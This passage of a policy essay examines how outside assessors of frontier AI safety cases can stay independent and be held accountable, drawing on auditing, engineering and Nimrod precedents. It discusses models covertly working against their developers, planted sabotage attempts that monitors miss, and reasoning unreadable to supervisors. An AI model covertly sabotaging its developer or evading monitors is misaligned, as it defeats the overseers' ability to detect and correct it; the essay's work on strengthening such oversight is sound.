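Employees also have to believe that they will not lose their jobs for talking to an assessor. On 1 October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three AI safety specialists, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

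The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's board, saying that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrible for the people who remained. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so talking to outsiders was part of his job.

Most of the letter was about the technical danger that models' written reasoning may become unreadable to human supervisors. A research manager at OpenAI replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with the letter's recommendations on this, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The part of the note that became public did not mention the alleged breach.

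Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee may break a disclosure rule while doing what the job seemed to require. Either way, colleagues who followed the story would probably tell the next evaluator less.

The hypothetical developer should therefore write down what staff may tell the assessor without asking permission, and name someone who will decide unclear cases within a day. It should promise not to punish anyone for sharing information in good faith under those rules. If it disciplines someone who has spoken to the assessor, it should tell the assessor, who can then judge whether other employees have become more guarded.

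### What the assessor may publish

A developer that can block reports can mislead the public even if it never edits them. Suppose ten evaluators examine a company's models, and seven reach favourable conclusions. If the company approves all seven favourable reports but only one of the three critical ones, readers will see seven favourable reports out of eight. Anthropic's first tier, in which evaluators need approval to publish, allows this selection.

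METR, in the third tier, does not need Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can complain publicly without revealing the hidden text. Earlier in the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, so an evaluator that holds out may get better terms.

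OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit will be hard to apply because nearly every serious finding about an internal system rests on confidential information, so a company could give a proper reason for most redactions it wanted. It would be safer to protect certain statements from redaction altogether. For example, the developer could remove the description of how its monitor works, but not the finding that the monitor missed 12 of 40 planted sabotage attempts.

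Transluce's agreement has a restriction that would be more serious for the hypothetical case. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. The hypothetical model is also for internal use only, so under these terms the public would see none of the assessor's results.

OpenAI has an understandable reason to keep an unreleased model secret from competitors. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to people outside management, on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disagreements directly to that committee if necessary. This is a useful safeguard, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. The hypothetical developer should also send the unredacted report to a government AI institute and let the assessor publish at least its conclusion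 on each claim.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Many software researchers similarly give a company 90 days to fix a security flaw before they describe it publicly. A delay makes sense for a prompt that gets past safeguards against biological weapons, but much less for a finding that the developer's tests were poorly designed, since nobody could use that finding to cause harm.

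The contract could allow a delay in publishing only for details that would help an attacker, and set a fixed end date for that delay. The developer should also report the finding immediately to the people deciding whether to use the model. Otherwise employees could spend three months using a model that the assessor already considers unsafe.

### Conflicts and cooling-off periods

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer needs some such check before it gives outsiders access to unreleased models. But the developer could use a vague worry about confidentiality to keep out a known critic. The evaluator should publish how many people the developer rejected and on which of the three grounds, without naming those people.

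OpenAI's announcement of the pilots also includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, during which a person may not take certain work. If evaluators may not take a job with the developer for a year after the assessment, they have less reason to please it, which protects the public. A ban on working on a rival's models for some months mainly protects the developer, by making evaluators less likely to carry its secrets to the rival, so a contract that contains only this ban does little for independence.

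A ban on work with rivals should apply to individuals, not whole organisations. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and so few groups can do this work that barring METR from either company would leave a large gap. Anthropic instead keeps the work of METR's team hidden from the rest of METR, even from researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. If the team finds a fault at Anthropic that probably exists at OpenAI too, it may therefore be unable to warn its colleagues until the finding is public. The hypothetical contract should allow an exception for warnings about urgent dangers, with the developer's secrets removed.

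Some ties last too long for a cooling-off period to help. For example, Faculty is paid to test Anthropic's models, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, is Anthropic's business partner. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Faculty could therefore test safeguards that its parent company helped fund.

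This arrangement looks odd given Anthropic's own requirements. According to Clubic, the company wants evaluators to have deep expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence here means owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially or operationally. Faculty's link to a major business partner is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that requirement, and SecureBio is not yet free to publish. Both can still supply useful evidence, but Anthropic should describe them as evaluators working on limited terms, and nobody should treat Faculty's results as an independent opinion on a safety case.

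### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for their clients

Even an honest auditor may hesitate to annoy the client who pays the bill. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

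The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again to check the auditors' readings.
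- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants, but most of it came from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

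### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The experiment shows that auditors can behave very differently when their clients no longer choose and pay them. It does not show that AI evaluators falsify results, and nothing in the 2026 agreements suggests that they do. Pressure would more probably affect how firmly evaluators word their conclusions or which concerns they pursue.

That kind of pressure is also harder to detect, because nobody can measure whether claim (c) is true in the way an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the smoke again. But a second team could recheck some of the evidence by rerunning a sample of the biology tests, attacking the safeguards again, or rereading transcripts that the first team had called harmless. The assessor would then know that somebody might check its work, which was an important part of the Gujarat system.

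Random assignment would be more difficult. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure the same pollutants, but only a few organisations can judge a frontier model, and each is good at different things. A lottery might assign a specialist in deception to judge claims about biology. An outside body could list two or three qualified candidates for each claim and draw one at random. Even a draw between two would stop the developer from always hiring the more lenient one.

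The regulator also mattered in the experiment because it received the audit reports and could punish plants that broke the limit. This gave plants a reason to cut their pollution once auditors reported it accurately. A developer with no regulator could ignore an honest report from a randomly chosen assessor.

The economists tested the changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A developer that paid into a central pool but still picked its own assessor, and had nobody repeat the tests, could not expect the same improvement.

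### Where the money could come from

A pool for frontier AI could work much like Gujarat's. Developers would pay in, and an independent board would choose and pay the assessors. The AI industry already has a small shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created in 2023 with more than $10 million in initial funding. It pays for research, not for judging safety cases, but it shows that competitors can fund something jointly.

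A voluntary pool would still depend on its largest members. If one developer supplied half the money, it could threaten to leave after a harsh report. A law could make the payments compulsory, or developers could commit to paying for five years at a time. The board would also need members whom the developers did not appoint.

Compulsory fees don't solve the problem if companies can choose who supervises them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and some banks could switch to or from other regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office, which had a reputation for leniency. Washington Mutual, one of its largest sources of fees, failed the following year, and Congress later abolished the office. An AI pool should therefore have a single board for all developers, or at least forbid developers to change boards after a bad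 report.

Public money would remove the developers' financial power more completely. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. A government AI institute could fill this role if a law gave it the same rights, though ministers might want good news about a national champion. Fixing the institute's budget for several years would make it harder for ministers to punish it for an unwelcome finding.

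Philanthropy is the quickest source of funding, because it needs neither a law nor an agreement among competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals and foundations and by support from public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Donors have no product to protect, but they may have strong views about how dangerous AI is, and an evaluator could drift towards the findings they expect. Some donors also have shares in developers. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Evaluators should therefore disclose their donors' large holdings in AI companies as well as their own.

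No pool exists yet for the hypothetical developer to use, and public examiners have no right to enter. Its best option is probably an assessor with philanthropic funding. If it must pay a commercial firm, it could place the whole fee with a neutral third party before the work starts. The third party would pay the firm once the firm delivered a complete report, whatever its conclusion. The developer then couldn't withhold the fee because it disliked the report, though it could still hire a different assessor the next year.

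### Evaluators' own rules

Until lawmakers set these terms, evaluators have to protect much of their independence themselves. They can refuse developers' fees, as METR and Transluce do, and disclose the terms they work under. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would openly describe the scope, access and other limits of the work.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to record the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If several evaluators fill in the same form, readers can compare a six-week pilot at one company with a longer assessment at another, and see which developer refused more requests.

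A shared set of minimum terms could also give evaluators more bargaining power. A developer that dislikes one group's demand for private interviews can currently offer the job to another that doesn't ask for them. Because so few groups are qualified, three or four could make this much harder if each publicly stated the minimum terms on which it would call its work independent. An evaluator could still accept weaker terms for a pilot, as Transluce has done, but would have to say which of the minimum terms the developer had not met.

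## Signing the opinion and answering for it

After the assessment, someone has to sign the conclusion. A useful signature identifies a person, specifies what they vouch for, and exposes them to some consequence if they were careless. For example, an American aviation designee who signs Form 8110-3 must list the exact reports and regulations that the approval covers.

Several people can sign the same safety case and mean different things by their signatures. An older UK government procedure for military safety case reports distinguishes three meanings. People who "agree" a report state that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. People who "endorse" it state that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. Whoever "authorises" it allows it to be issued and accepts responsibility.

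None of these signatories has said that the evidence is strong enough to support the claims, which is what the hypothetical developer needs from its outside assessor. If the assessor signs under the single word "approved", readers can interpret it however they like.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers put a personal seal on structural plans. In July 1981, two walkways at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Jack Gillum, president of the engineering firm, had sealed the plans. His employee Daniel Duncan had led the structural work.

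The original design hung both walkways from the roof on the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Duncan told the architect that the new arrangement was safe without having done the calculations to check.

The engineers also missed a later chance to find the mistake, according to Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). After the roof above the lobby collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid the firm extra to check the whole structure there. The engineers checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

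Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the state appeals court agreed. Under Missouri law, a seal made the engineer responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, so he was responsible for Duncan's failings as well as his own. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but the court held that custom could not override the statute. An AI assessor who relies on someone else's tests would be wise to say so in writing, even if everyone in the field relies on others' tests.

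The board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen. It had to show gross negligence, which the court accepted as meaning "conscious indifference to a professional duty", but not that anyone was hurt. A similar rule would suit frontier AI, because it should be possible to discipline a careless assessor without waiting for a catastrophe. But the rule works only if the assessor has a licence that can be taken away, and AI assessors don't need a licence.

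### Signing company accounts

Executives often sign for more than they could check themselves. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Under the act's criminal provision, an executive who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful.

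Prosecutors can find it hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, former head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive they charged under the act. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who denied knowing about it.

The duty to tell the auditors about weaknesses is the part most worth copying for AI. An executive could certify that the company has told the assessor about every sign its staff have reported of the model covertly working against its developer, but could not honestly certify claim (c), that the model never does this.

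It is less obvious who may sue an outside auditor over a mistake. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on the certificate when it lent Stern money, and sued the accountants when Stern went bankrupt.

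In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that the lender could not sue the accountants for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried that one careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let the lender sue for fraud, because accountants who claim to know something without a real basis for it may be liable even if they believed it. Many American courts now also let a limited group of people sue for negligence if the accountant knew they would rely on the report.

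An AI assessor could reduce this uncertainty by naming the people entitled to rely on its opinion, such as the developer's board and a government AI institute. That would not necessarily stop a lawsuit by someone the model had injured, who might never have heard of the opinion.

### The Nimrod safety case

Before the Nimrod fire in 2006, several organisations had signed off a safety case that some of them had barely read. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and a project team at Britain's Ministry of Defence finished the work in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the later inquiry. In his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had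 flown for 30 years.

The safety case contained plain errors of fact, several of which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists:

- It claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but there was no such system there.
- It described a very hot air duct as being in use only when the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
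- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could probably have corrected these errors quickly. But very few people at the aircraft's home base even knew the safety case existed, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

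BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ had never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team also signed, then wrongly classed the fire hazard as tolerable.

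QinetiQ's signature may have done more harm than no signature, because the project team could rely on it instead of checking BAE's work. On paper, QinetiQ might have looked like a suitable assessor, since it belonged to neither the manufacturer nor the project team and had plenty of engineers.

Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and shorter safety cases that the armed services would write themselves with help from flight and ground crews. These recommendations are compatible with using outside assessors. He objected to hiring outsiders to write the case, because they knew too little about how the aircraft was used, but he wanted regulation and auditing to be thoroughly independent.

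Haddon-Cave also wanted clearer personal responsibility. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he recalled that the ministry had so many safety committees and rules that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what. His statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) welcomed the government's plan for "duty holders", named people who answer for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate.

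The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). One that it rejected was for a professional body for safety experts, which might have given careless signers a professional standing to lose. The inquiry strongly criticised three managers at BAE, three members of the ministry's team and two at QinetiQ. But a London Review of Books blog post notes that the wing commander who signed off the safety case had since risen two ranks to air commodore.

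### Does a signature improve judgment?

Auditing provides some of the best evidence on personal signatures. From 2009, Britain required the partner in charge of a company audit to sign in their own name as well as the firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared accounts from before and after the change and found fewer signs that companies were manipulating their profits. Auditors also expressed reservations more often and charged more. But the rule took effect during a financial crisis, which may have made auditors more careful anyway.

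Studies elsewhere have been less encouraging. Researchers found no clear improvement in audits after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence of improvement in the United States, where audit firms have had to disclose the partner's name since 2017.

These studies examine the effect of putting a name to the work, not the effect of liability. Under the British law, signing exposes the partner to no extra civil liability, so if the signature did improve British audits, it was probably because partners wanted to protect their reputations. This helps AI assessors, who can start signing in their own names without waiting for a law or an insurance policy.

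Psychology experiments suggest that the way people are held accountable affects how they reason. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. If they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have already decided.

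An AI assessor always knows what answer the developer wants, so having to explain an opinion to the developer could make the assessor less critical. It would be better for the assessor to expect questions from a second team that has no stake in the answer. That team should judge how well the assessor did the assessment, not whether the opinion turned out to be right.

Some direct evidence about the effects of liability comes from medicine. American service members treated at military hospitals generally can't sue for malpractice, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to find that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. At least in those hospitals, the threat of a lawsuit seems to have led to extra tests and treatment but not better results. An extra test of a frontier model may be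 more useful than an extra hospital scan, but an assessor who fears a lawsuit could still spend weeks on tests that look thorough and reveal little.

### What liability could cost

Assessors can also protect themselves by claiming less. An accountant who does a limited review of accounts typically reports that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem. Readers know roughly what that means because professional standards set out what the accountant must do. No such standard exists for claim (c), so an assessor could use the same words after four months of investigation or an afternoon of reading.

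AI assessors could also struggle to get insurance, as building assessors did after the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017. Mortgage lenders began asking for a professional's signature on a form about the safety of a building's outside walls. Insurers restricted cover for this work, so too few people could sign, and many owners couldn't sell their flats. The government eventually backed an insurance scheme for the assessors. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies.

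Even an insured assessor could not pay for a catastrophe. If a model caused $1 billion in damage, all of METR's $71 million in recent funding commitments would cover only 7% of the loss. If a lawsuit would already bankrupt an organisation, damages ten times larger give it little extra reason to be careful.

Some experts will refuse to sign an opinion they must answer for. In 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, Italy, a few days after experts held a meeting that many residents found reassuring. In 2012 a court sentenced six experts and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter. The head of Italy's national commission on major risks resigned in protest, saying that its members could not work calmly under such a threat. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in 2014. So few people can judge a frontier model that even a handful of similar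 resignations would matter.

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, meaning legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable, which could happen if the protection were too broad. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee company auditors. That combination seems better than unlimited liability, because an assessor could lose the right to practise for failing to read the reports, as QinetiQ did, but would not be ruined by an honest mistake.

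### Who signs for frontier AI

Developers' executives make the main decisions about frontier models. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety group gives advice, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both documents identify who decides, but neither requires a certificate like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which carries a personal penalty for a false statement. These policies change often, so the hypothetical developer's safety case should record the date of the decision and the names of the people who made it.

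Outsiders usually sign for much less than the whole safety case. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their work as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) writes that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. This rightly leaves the decision with the company, but it may also mean that no outsider ever has to say whether the whole case holds.

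It isn't publicly clear whether any outside assessor accepts liability for an opinion on a frontier model, because most of the contracts are private. Professional firms in other fields commonly cap what a client can recover. The developer should publish any such cap with the opinion, since an assessor that only has to refund its fee if the opinion is wrong has less to lose than readers may assume.

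State laws put most of the legal pressure on companies. California's frontier AI act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, but the act doesn't require an executive to certify anything personally. Illinois can fine a developer that fails to get a required audit. California sued OpenAI over what ITPro reports as 80 incidents involving a "loss of control".

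California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and the lead auditor to sign the audit report. For now, licensed accountants who audit AI systems under the state's AB 1405 may face the clearest professional consequences, because California's accountancy board can investigate them. A machine learning researcher doing the same audit has no equivalent licence to lose.

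Unless a law settles the matter, courts will probably apply ordinary negligence and misrepresentation rules to AI assessors, which would make the wording of an opinion important.

### Two opinions on claim (c)

Suppose the assessor finds nothing seriously wrong with the argument for claim (c). The lead assessor could write an unqualified opinion:

> I have assessed the developer's safety case. In my opinion, the model does not covertly work against its developer.
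>
> Name, lead assessor, 1 June 2027

Or the lead assessor could limit the opinion to what the team examined:

> The developer's board and the government AI institute may rely on this opinion.
>
> From February to May 2027, my team of six examined version 14 of the model, as employees use it for research and programming with monitoring switched on. We read 2,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 90,000 in the internal trial, and used software to search the rest. We planted 60 sabotage attempts, and the monitors caught 57. The developer refused one request, for the records of an earlier training run, because it considered them a trade secret.
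>
> We found no covert attempt to work against the developer. In my opinion, the evidence supports claim (c) for this use until 31 August 2027. I give no opinion on public release, on later versions, or on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This opinion lapses if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or weakens the monitoring.
>
> Name, lead assessor, 1 June 2027

The unqualified opinion is false if the model has covertly worked against its developer even once, in any setting. But it would be surprisingly hard to hold the signer to it. A negligence case would normally depend on whether the signer took reasonable care, not on whether the conclusion was right, and the opinion doesn't describe any of the work behind it. Cardozo's point about accountants is a greater danger to the signer. No current test can show that a model never covertly works against its developer, so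 a lawyer could argue that the signer claimed knowledge nobody has.

The limited opinion gives other people much more that they can check before anything goes wrong. A second team could confirm that the assessors read the 2,000 transcripts and planted 60 attempts, and ask whether the developer had refused any other requests. If the sample contained an obvious case of sabotage, the signer would have to explain why the team missed it, but would not have to answer for a version that the developer retrained in July.

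Readers can also work out how much doubt remains. If the team would recognise sabotage when it read it, finding none in 2,000 random transcripts means, at 95% confidence, that there could still be up to about 135 cases among the 90,000. The software search should lower that number, but nobody knows by how much. The monitors missed three of 60 attempts, so they could plausibly miss about 12% of similar attempts, and perhaps more of those a clever model devised itself.

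The last sentence of the limited opinion follows a recommendation by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. But the signer shouldn't take the limits too far. An opinion that said only that the team had noticed no problems in the documents it received would carry little risk for the signer, but it would be nearly useless to the board. The signer has to reach a conclusion about the claim, and that conclusion has to be one that later evidence could contradict.

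The developer's chief executive should sign a separate statement on the same day, declaring that, to their knowledge, the company has told the assessor about every suspected case of covert behaviour, and that they accept the remaining risk of letting employees use the model. If an engineer reported such a case to the chief executive and nobody told the assessor, the chief executive would have to answer for the omission.
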